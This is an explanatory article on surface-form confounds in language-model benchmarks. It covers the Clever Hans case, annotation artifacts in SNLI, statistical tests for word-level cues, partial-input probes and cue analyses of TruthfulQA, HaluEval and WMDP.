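# Surface-form confounds in language-model benchmarks, and test sets that hold the wording fixed

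## What is a surface-form confound?

A benchmark is a set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the questions are usually text. The surface form of a question is its words, word order, length, punctuation and layout, as opposed to what it asks. A surface-form confound is a feature of the surface form, such as length, the word "not" or a common question pattern, that happens to correlate with the correct answer. For example, if the right options are longer than the wrong ones, a model can score well by choosing long options, and its score may reflect that feature rather than the ability the test is meant to measure.

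### Items, keys and chance

Test makers call a single question an item. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, which makes the GRE admissions test, counts the answer choices as part of the item too. In a multiple-choice item, the correct option is the key and the wrong ones are distractors, which item writers often base on common mistakes. For example, suppose that in a short story a dog sleeps in the kitchen and a cat sits on the windowsill. If an item asks where the cat is and offers the kitchen, the windowsill, the garden and the stairs, the key is the windowsill.

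Someone who has not read the story and picks at random will get such items right one time in four. This is chance accuracy: 25% with four options, 50% with true/false statements. Some human exams correct for it. Under formula scoring, as ETS describes it, each wrong answer costs a fraction of a point, and the test maker sets the fraction so that random guessing gains nothing on average. With four options the fraction is a third, since 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. Another correction is Cohen's kappa,

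$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the accuracy a solver reaches and $P_e$ the accuracy that chance would give. Guessing comes out at 0 and a perfect score at 1. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, used kappa because their nineteen benchmarks had anywhere from two to seven options. Both corrections treat guessing as the only alternative to having the ability. A confound breaks exactly that assumption.

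A score well above chance doesn't establish that a test measures the intended ability. Social scientists use the word "construct" for something that can't be measured directly, such as reading comprehension, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Researchers instead choose a task and a scoring rule and argue that together they stand in for the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into an ability (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering the problems) and a scoring rule (an exact match with the right answer). It uses "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the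 articles presented evidence for the validity of their own benchmark.

Educational testers call this threat construct-irrelevant variance, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education defines as differences in scores that come from extraneous factors and distort what the scores mean. For example, weak readers lose marks on an arithmetic exam written in difficult English for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A confound in the wording has the opposite effect, giving models marks they haven't earned through the skill being tested.

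One standard check on validity is whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. This check is worth doing, but it is weak at detecting confounds. Two teams that write their items the same way may put the same giveaway into both benchmarks, and the scores will then agree because of the giveaway.

### Clever Hans

A horse called Hans is the classic example of getting right answers from the wrong source. In the early 1900s his owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, travelled around Germany with him. Hans seemed to add, divide, tell the time and read German, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers investigated and concluded that there were no tricks.

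The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and used blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly (89%) when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. Questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last one, often with a tiny jerk of the head, and Hans stopped tapping when that happened. Von Osten had no idea that he was giving signals. Pfungst's book *Clever Hans* also describes how he took the horse's role, tapping out numbers that people beside him were thinking of, and frequently saw the same jerk of the head.

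Animal researchers have worried about the "Clever Hans effect" ever since. Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) point out in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* that experimenters usually know the solution they hope to see. Some laboratories use apparatus that keeps animal and experimenter apart. Hans could reliably read people, as long as there was somebody to read. Counting correct answers could not have exposed this, because a horse that really did arithmetic would have produced the same taps. Pfungst exposed it by changing what the horse could see while keeping the arithmetic the same.

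### A quiz with a giveaway

A written test has no face to watch, but its wording can do the same job. Take the story of the dog and the cat again, and a quiz of 100 statements about it, 50 true and 50 false. They happen to fall out like this:

| | Contains "not" | No "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40 (e.g. "The dog is not in the kitchen") | 10 (e.g. "The cat is in the garden") | 50 |
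| True | 10 (e.g. "The cat is not in the kitchen") | 40 (e.g. "The cat is on the windowsill") | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a program answers "false" to any statement that contains "not" and "true" to any other. It gets 40 of the 50 statements with "not" right, and 40 of the 50 without. It scores 80% without using the story, and would score the same on a quiz about tax law with the same counts. Corrections for guessing do not help much. Formula scoring for true/false items subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which leaves the program with 80 − 20 = 60 points, where a random guesser expects none. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a convention under which anything above 0.6 is considerable agreement.

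The confound also distorts the scores of models that can solve some of the items. A model that solves only 50 of 100 items, spread evenly over the table, and uses the "not" rule for the rest would average 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90. A score of 90 is usually taken to mean that the model solved 80 items and guessed on the other 20, getting half of them right.

The word "not" is a confound in this quiz regardless of who takes it, because of how the 100 statements are distributed in the table. It becomes a cue when a solver uses it. The solver's rule that "not" means false is a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on a test set without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. The paper calls a correlation spurious when it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant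 to the task, and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

Relevance depends on the task, though. Their example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. The background is relevant if the task is to classify the birds by where they live, but not if it is to classify them by their bodies. Similarly, "not" is part of the subject matter in a test of whether a model understands negation, but a solver that ignores the rest of the sentence should still not be able to pass.

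The terminology in this field is inconsistent. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) mention "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" among several names for closely related problems in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Steinmann and colleagues advise against calling the feature itself a "confounder", because in causal research a confounder is a common cause of two things. In the quiz, the common cause would be the item writer's decision to make a statement false, if that decision led to both the "not" and the answer "false". The term "surface-form confound" uses a looser sense, in which a confound is anything that varies along with the thing under test.

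Real cues are seldom as simple as the presence of one word. Length, for example, varies by degree, and a classifier (a program that sorts things into classes) may weigh several features at once and score each answer by how likely it is to be correct. Turning these scores into verdicts requires a cut-off, but a measure called AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't need one. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the quiz, true statements take the place of correct answers and false statements that of wrong ones. If each statement scores 1 when it lacks "not" and 0 when it contains it, a random true statement outscores a random false one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32. A tie counts half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

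Accuracy and AUC are similar here, but they can differ. If 90 of the 100 statements were false, a solver that always answered "false" would have 90% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) rely on AUC in *Judging by the Cover* for this reason. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, their classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715, using six features of the wording and without seeing the questions.

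### Contamination and prompt sensitivity

People often confuse surface-form confounds with contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test items as contamination, as well as the items themselves. This material gets into the training data when, for instance, a web crawler copies the benchmark's files or a blogger works through the questions.

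A model that had memorised the dog-and-cat quiz would score 100, which would be at least as misleading as the "not" rule's 80. This problem is contamination, and it depends on what a particular model saw in training. A confound is part of the test itself, so it is there even for a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the quiz. If the same writer produced 100 new statements with the same fondness for "not", the new quiz would have the same confound, even though no model had seen it. A model could still memorise a quiz that had no cues in it.

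Contamination and surface-form confounds overlap in places. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists a "distributional" type of contamination, in which the items are new but their pattern is so common in the training data that a model can bypass the reasoning. Its example is newly written word problems that models solve but often fail once someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. No item has leaked, but the familiar template serves as a cue. Contamination can also teach a cue. A model trained on half of the quiz, answers included, could learn the "not" rule and apply it to the other half.

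Prompt sensitivity is a different problem, in which the model's answer changes with the wording, whether or not the wording gives the answer away. A model might agree that the cat is on the windowsill and then deny that the windowsill is where the cat is, though neither sentence hints at the right answer. The way researchers grade multiple-choice items can produce the same effect. One standard method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that the same answer can score differently in different words, since rarer words get lower probabilities. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a related problem called "surface form competition", in which the probability of one answer is split among several spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS",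 so the most likely string may not be the right answer. "Surface form" there means one way of writing an answer, and it doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

To measure sensitivity, researchers reword an item and keep its answer. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) tests a model on each item in four formats, with three paraphrases per format, and counts a format as solved if the model gets at least two of the three right. Comparing the share of items solved in at least one format with the share solved in all four shows how much the model's success depends on format. Such a test can miss a confound. The "not" program, for example, gives the same answer to every paraphrase that keeps the "not", because it relies on that word.

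### What "fixed form" means

The obvious defence is to stop the wording from varying with the answer. In a fixed-form test set, items share their wording except for the part that decides the answer. A loose version balances a single feature, so that "not", for example, appears as often in true statements as in false ones, and lets everything else vary. A stricter version keeps one sentence frame, such as "The … is in the …", and changes only the nouns. An even stricter version uses matched pairs with the same words, length and punctuation, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". If only the dog did the chasing, only the first statement is true. Some difference must remain, because two items identical in every respect, including the story, would have the same answer. The designer's job is to make that difference the thing being tested.

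Educational testers already use "fixed-form test" to mean something else. In Center for Assessment's *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2025), it means a test that gives every student a predetermined set of items, unlike an adaptive test, where the difficulty of the items depends on the student's earlier answers. In *Test Administration Models* (2013), Becker and Bergstrom likewise use it for tests in which everyone who receives a given form gets the same items, though a computer may shuffle their order. The dog-and-cat quiz is fixed-form in the testers' sense, since every solver gets the same 100 statements, but the "not" program still scores 80% on it.

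Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that in a fully controlled benchmark, nobody should be able to predict the correct answer from single words or pairs of words. Suppose a designer rewrites the quiz to meet that standard, and the "not" program drops to 50% while some language model still scores 80%. Single words and word pairs can no longer explain the model's score, but there may be other explanations.

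## How do cues get into test items, and how are they found?

The writer of the dog-and-cat quiz could easily make a false statement by adding "not" to a true one. Crowd workers, who do small writing jobs online for pay, did the same when researchers hired them to build datasets for a task called natural language inference. Much of what researchers know about surface-form confounds comes from studying what those workers wrote.

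### Where cues come from

An item in natural language inference has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The solver labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs, researchers showed workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

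Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf classifier using only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. The task has no sensible answer without a premise, yet the classifier correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more kinds of text, it scored about 53% against a baseline of 35%.

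The workers developed habits for each type of hypothesis. For contradictions they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or described someone as "sleeping", which rules out almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. For entailments they used a vaguer word ("animal" for "dog") or deleted words, and for neutral hypotheses they added a detail, such as an adjective or a reason. As a result, the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have relied on many small habits to reach its score.

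The instructions probably contributed to these cues. Their example had two dogs running through a field, with a sample entailment about "animals outdoors" and a sample neutral sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick". Generic nouns, the word "outdoors" and purpose clauses then appeared throughout the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, where "annotation" means writing and labelling data. These artifacts are not limited to SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which, on six of ten inference datasets, models that saw only the hypothesis beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. In a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, models trained on the endings alone had already matched the best systems of the time.

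A multiple-choice item needs several wrong answers, and a hurried writer can choose ones that make the correct answer stand out. One item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro these options without the question. It correctly chose the car engine because that was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. Item-writing guides for human exams already advise writers to keep the options alike in content.

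Length is another common cue. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical questions about images, counts length as a shortcut when the key is the single longest option. To fix such an item, a language model rewrites one or two distractors until at least one is five or more characters longer than the key. But if an editor did this to every item, the key would never be the longest option, and a guesser could rule out the longest of four options and have a one-in-three chance of guessing the key.

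Educational testers check for weak distractors by counting how many people choose them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a guideline that each distractor should attract about 5% of examinees, except on very easy questions that more than 90% get right. If two of an item's three distractors are implausible, an examinee who rules them out has an even chance of guessing the key.

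Benchmark makers increasingly have language models write the wrong answers, so a correct answer written by a person may stand out. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. The highest score was 58.5%, by Meta's LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. The researchers suspect that the model could tell human writing from model writing.

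Having a model write everything does not solve the problem either. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses from the original SNLI instructions. A classifier given only the hypotheses reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 put "swimming in a pool" into more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses also did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on human ones, so GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same cues as the crowd workers', and more consistently.

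Cues can also get in when items are collected rather than written, if the two classes come from different sources. This is the case in SelfAware, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words of a question but not their order, and it separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.87. On CREPE, where all the questions come from one Reddit forum and some rest on a false premise, the same kind of classifier reached only 0.59.

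This difference affects how to interpret other results on SelfAware. Wagner also trained classifiers on the internal activations of five language models to test whether the models register that a question has no answer. These scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, but vocabulary alone is enough to score 0.87, so the high scores are weak evidence of near-perfect knowledge. On CREPE the classifiers scored only 0.69 to 0.73, but vocabulary explains less of that result.

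### A test for single words

Most of these cues appear only in the proportions across a test set, so reading the items one at a time will not reveal them. "The dog is not in the kitchen" is a good false statement on its own, but "not" becomes a cue if it appears more often in false statements than in true ones.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard for how often each label should occur with a given word. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, each should be equally likely given any word. They reason that people understand sentences by combining words, so a solver that can get the label from one word has learned something about how the dataset was made but little about language.

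They also model how a biased writer departs from this standard. Suppose the writer draws statements from a pool in which exactly half of those containing "not" are false. Whenever a true statement with "not" comes up, the writer throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Of every 100 such statements, all 50 false ones go into the quiz, along with $50(1-r)$ of the true ones. The share of false statements among those with "not" is therefore

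$$\frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With no bias ($r = 0$) the share is one half, and it rises to 1 as $r$ rises to 1. The dog-and-cat quiz, where 40 of the 50 statements with "not" were false, corresponds to $r = 0.75$, since 1/1.25 = 0.8. Gardner and colleagues use the model as a rough description of what biased writing produces, and do not think people actually write this way.

To check a real dataset, they compare the share they observe with the share an unbiased process would give:

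$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so $z$ is the gap between $\hat{p}$ and $p_0$ as a multiple of that size. For "not" in the quiz, $n = 50$, $\hat{p} = 0.8$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, so the denominator is $\sqrt{0.25/50} \approx 0.071$ and $z = 0.3/0.071 \approx 4.2$. An unbiased writer would produce a split that lopsided about once in 100,000 quizzes.

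The formula also shows why smaller biases can be detected in a larger dataset. A writer with a much milder bias might have $r = 0.18$, so that about 55% of statements with "not" are false. With 50 such statements, $z$ is 0.7, which is not distinguishable from chance. With 5,000, it is 7.1. The bias is the same, but chance variation in the percentage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Collecting more data from the same process therefore makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it. Hiring more writers helps only with habits that differ from person to person, not with a habit that all of them picked up from the same instructions.

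Testing every word in a dataset will produce some large values of $z$ by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the number of words. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and allowed a 1 in 100 chance of any false positive among them, which puts the cut-off for a single word at roughly $z = 5$. (They set $p_0$ to 1/3 because SNLI has three labels.) The quiz's "not" would miss that cut-off but would easily pass the lower one for a vocabulary of thirty words.

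Many words in SNLI passed. Some, such as "nobody", had been found in earlier studies. Others were very common words only slightly associated with a label, which a ranking by strength of association overlooks. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. In a random sample of 24% of the data, far fewer words stood out, as the theory predicts.

A high $z$ means that a lean is probably real, but it can still be tiny. To see whether such leans affect a model, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when shown the words most associated with that label than when shown the least associated ones. As they acknowledge, nobody uses a model on one-word inputs, so the result only suggests what happens in full sentences.

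### Words that are supposed to matter

One objection to the competency standard is that some words legitimately carry information about the answer. A review that contains "amazing" is probably positive, for example. Gardner and colleagues agree that the word is useful for sorting reviews, but they consider it a distraction when testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions, because "amazing" can follow "not" or appear in a sarcastic sentence.

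Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks this fails to distinguish words that merely occur with a label from words that help determine it. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the praise, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" removes it. "Pizza" could also go with criticism among reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult.

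Eisenstein also shows how strict the standard is, using toy reviews made of a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective. For no part to predict the verdict, reviewers would have to praise every food equally often and use negated phrases such as "wasn't" in exactly half of their favourable reviews and half of their unfavourable ones. "Wasn't disappointing" would then be as common as "was delicious". Nobody writes like that, and longer sentences add more conditions. Almost every word in real text will therefore correlate slightly with the label, and a $z$-test on a big enough dataset will flag it. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a problem.

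Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to decide which features a solver should ignore. They ask whether the label would change if the feature changed (necessity), and whether adding the feature would be enough to produce the label (sufficiency). The name of a film's director is neither necessary nor sufficient for a review to be positive. A negation is often necessary, because any reader has to notice it to label the text correctly, but it isn't sufficient. A good solver should therefore ignore the director's name, but use "not" together with the rest of the text.

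Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader with no other information should assume that the recipient is happy. A model trained on a dataset with every such tendency balanced out would not learn to make such assumptions.

These are good arguments against treating a high $z$ as proof that something is wrong, or deleting every item that contains a flagged word. But they are partly about training data, where a designer may want a model to pick up useful tendencies. They are weaker as a defense of cues in a test, because a solver that relies on "not" alone should fail it.

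### Hiding part of the item

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that word counts also miss abstract patterns, such as a hypothesis that reuses most of the premise's words. They don't show whether a model uses a cue, either. A partial-input probe can detect more kinds of cue. It removes something a solver needs and tests whether the answers can still be recovered.

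Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of each item to keep, removes the rest from both the training set and the test set, trains a model from scratch on what remains of the training items, and scores it on what remains of the test items. In the dog-and-cat quiz, the researcher would hide the story, and a model that learns the "not" rule would still score well above 50%. The SNLI classifier that saw only hypotheses was a probe of this kind. For questions about pictures, researchers hide the picture.

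With today's language models, researchers can skip the training and put the stripped item in a prompt. A model's blind accuracy is the share of multiple-choice items it answers correctly with the question hidden. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, has the model answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It uses a second prompt to check whether the guess matches the original question or at least calls for the same knowledge.

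A probe that scores no better than chance does not prove that a dataset is free of cues. Feng and colleagues showed this with a modified version of SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and chose the words so that only the pair identified the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, and A with D meant neutral. A model that sees only one of the sentences cannot infer the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can get every item right without understanding either sentence.

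Something similar happens in the real dataset, SNLI. A stronger model that saw only the hypotheses got 70.1% of the items right. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the items that had looked immune to shortcuts. One of these had a premise ending in "camera" and the hypothesis "the young boy is crying." In the training data, people near a camera were usually smiling, so the model could guess contradiction from the pair, though a person given only those words would have no grounds for an answer.

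A probe also finds only the cues that its classifier can detect. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, repeated the hypothesis-only test on SNLI with RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, and got 71.9%, compared with the original 67.0%. The dataset was the same, so the earlier classifier had missed some of the cues, and RoBERTa may have missed some too.

A high score is also harder to interpret than it looks. In the item about where the cat is, someone who has not read the story might well choose the windowsill from knowing about cats, without any quirk of style giving the answer away.

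Balepur and colleagues (2024) found signs that language models do this as well. They first checked whether the models had memorised the test items by giving them each question with all four options replaced by the correct answer, so that only a memory of the letter could help, and it barely did. They then asked the models to work out the missing question from the options and answer it. On a science benchmark called ARC, LLaMA-2 reached the correct answer in 43 cases through an inferred question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of those cases, the inferred question meant the same as the original.

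In the 2025 follow-up, all twelve newer models tested scored well above chance from the options alone, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 samples of the models' written reasoning. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, a model recalled relevant facts, ruled out an option that said something false about what spiders eat, or tried to guess the question. When models that tried to guess the question chose the right option on ARC, they had recovered the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect what a model actually does, and the researchers could not rule out that some items had leaked into training. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by style alone.

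Whether this excuses the benchmark depends on what it is meant to measure. A science test arguably still measures knowledge of science, though leniently, when a model passes it by knowing science and guessing the question. But a reading test doesn't measure reading if a model can pass it using only what it already knows about cats.

A successful probe shows that a model could do well while ignoring part of the item, but not that a model given the whole item does so, though people often draw that conclusion. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that models given full SNLI items were ignoring the premise, because models trained on full items did much better on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve. The best of these models scored 93.4% on those items and 72.7% on the rest. But even on the items where the classifier had failed, 72.7% is more than twice what guessing would give.

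Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took items from SNLI and a related dataset that a simple model had solved, and edited the context to change the correct label, leaving the sentence with the cues the same. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says that she is riding it in a desert. The edited premise puts her on the ox in the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis would now be wrong.

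On 600 such items, a RoBERTa model trained on the original, cue-ridden data scored between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of edit. It scored 42% on the eighth, SNLI items whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The title of their paper therefore slightly overstates the result, since the model mostly used the context but in some cases seems to have relied on the cues.

Researchers now apply the same logic to AI judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies judges that read the record of an AI agent's failed task and identify where the agent went wrong. The method moves a cue to another place in the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

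## How strong are the cues in current benchmarks, and do models use them?

As the SNLI experiments showed, a benchmark can contain strong cues that a model mostly ignores. A simple classifier can detect a cue, because its presence depends only on the test items. Showing that models rely on the cue usually takes an experiment that changes it and measures how the score changes.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

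TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and its original multiple-choice format gave several wrong answers for each question. Namjoo and colleagues recount that in 2025 Turner and Kurzeja showed how well test-taking tricks worked on this format. One trick was to pick the odd one out. Another was to rule out options that paraphrase each other, since two options with the same meaning can't both be the single correct answer. With tricks like these, even a small classifier that never saw the questions came close to the best scores of the time.

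TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version, which they recommend as the default, that pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Neither trick works with only two options. But the correct answers could still differ from the incorrect ones in style. Chandak and colleagues soon trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the answers without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

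That figure doesn't reveal what the model picked up on. A language model knows facts as well as styles, and it may have recognized some of the answers as true. Namjoo and colleagues therefore built a probe that knows no facts. It reduces each answer to six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its tokens (the words and word fragments into which the text is split)
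- the share of its words that are distinct

A logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, then estimates whether the answer is true.

The new version has 790 questions with two answers each. The researchers trained the classifier on four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. They kept both answers to a question in the same fifth, so the classifier never trained on one and was tested on the other. This gave the 68.9% accuracy and AUC of 0.715 mentioned earlier. The best model on one public leaderboard for TruthfulQA scored 66.9% in May 2026. The comparison is loose, since the leaderboard scores answers to questions and the classifier isn't given the questions, but a program that counts words shouldn't score in that range on a benchmark of truthfulness.

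Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Dropping the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5% and AUC to 0.641, and dropping both negation features lowered AUC to 0.592. Dropping only the feature for an opening negation made almost no difference, presumably because the count already covers it. Removing either hedging or word count lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

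It is debatable whether negation counts as a confound here. The questions are about things people wrongly believe, so "No" is often the right answer and a sensible guess for someone who knows only the test's subject. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a general test of whether a model understands truth should not give away so much through style. Their argument is convincing as far as the score goes, because a solver can get well above 50% by knowing that the questions are about myths, without knowing which beliefs are myths.

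### Cues in other benchmarks

The researchers ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks, with very different results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Telling accurate answers from made-up ones | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | The same, for medical questions | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (two options) | Rejecting popular falsehoods | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 0.641 |
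| SNLI | Natural language inference | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 0.509 |

The cue in HaluEval QA is length. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a solver can do extremely well by calling every long answer false. The later benchmark HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval QA, and on those the six features reach an AUC of 0.971. In MedHallu, word count alone reaches only 0.710, and the other features account for the rest of the score.

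A low figure in the table is weak evidence that a benchmark is free of surface cues, because Namjoo and colleagues designed the six features for TruthfulQA. On SNLI, for example, the AUC is only 0.591, yet the hypothesis-only classifier described earlier got 67% of the items right. High figures are easier to interpret. The figure for HaluEval QA is high, so a good score on that benchmark might mean very little, whichever model gets it.

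### Cues in WMDP

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous topics. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard has removed such knowledge from a model, so a low score is the goal, and a cue can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

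Researchers trained one language model on ordinary web text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. To measure what the filter had removed, they made two new versions of the test.

For a "robust" version, they gave three open models the options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The highest score was from Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data ends before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the questions. All three models got the same 405 questions right. If they had been guessing at random, that would have happened about 20 times (1,273 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4). O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 and kept the other 868. Their own models scored as follows:

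| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 "shortcut" questions | 868 "robust" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model's score falls by almost ten points when the 405 questions are removed, but not all of that drop should be attributed to cues. The strong filter lowered the model's accuracy by 24 points on those questions, compared with 8.5 on the rest. The filter removed knowledge of biology, not the habit of picking long options, so it should have had little effect if the questions could be answered from style alone. Many of the "shortcut" questions therefore apparently test knowledge of biology, as one would expect if the models that flagged them used what they knew to work out the missing question. The strongly filtered model still got 49% of the 405 right,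 nearly twice the chance rate, and cues are a plausible reason for part of that.

For the other version, O'Brien and colleagues used a cloze test. They removed the options from the prompt and computed the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, correcting for length. Because the model never sees the options together, it can't pick the longest option or the odd one out. The researchers removed 197 questions that don't work without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer or those asking which of several things is the most harmful. In the original format, "all of the above" can also help a guesser, because someone who recognizes two correct options can choose it without knowing anything about the third. On the remaining 1,076 questions, the filtered models scored at about chance level, whereas on the robust multiple-choice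 questions they had scored nine or ten points above it.

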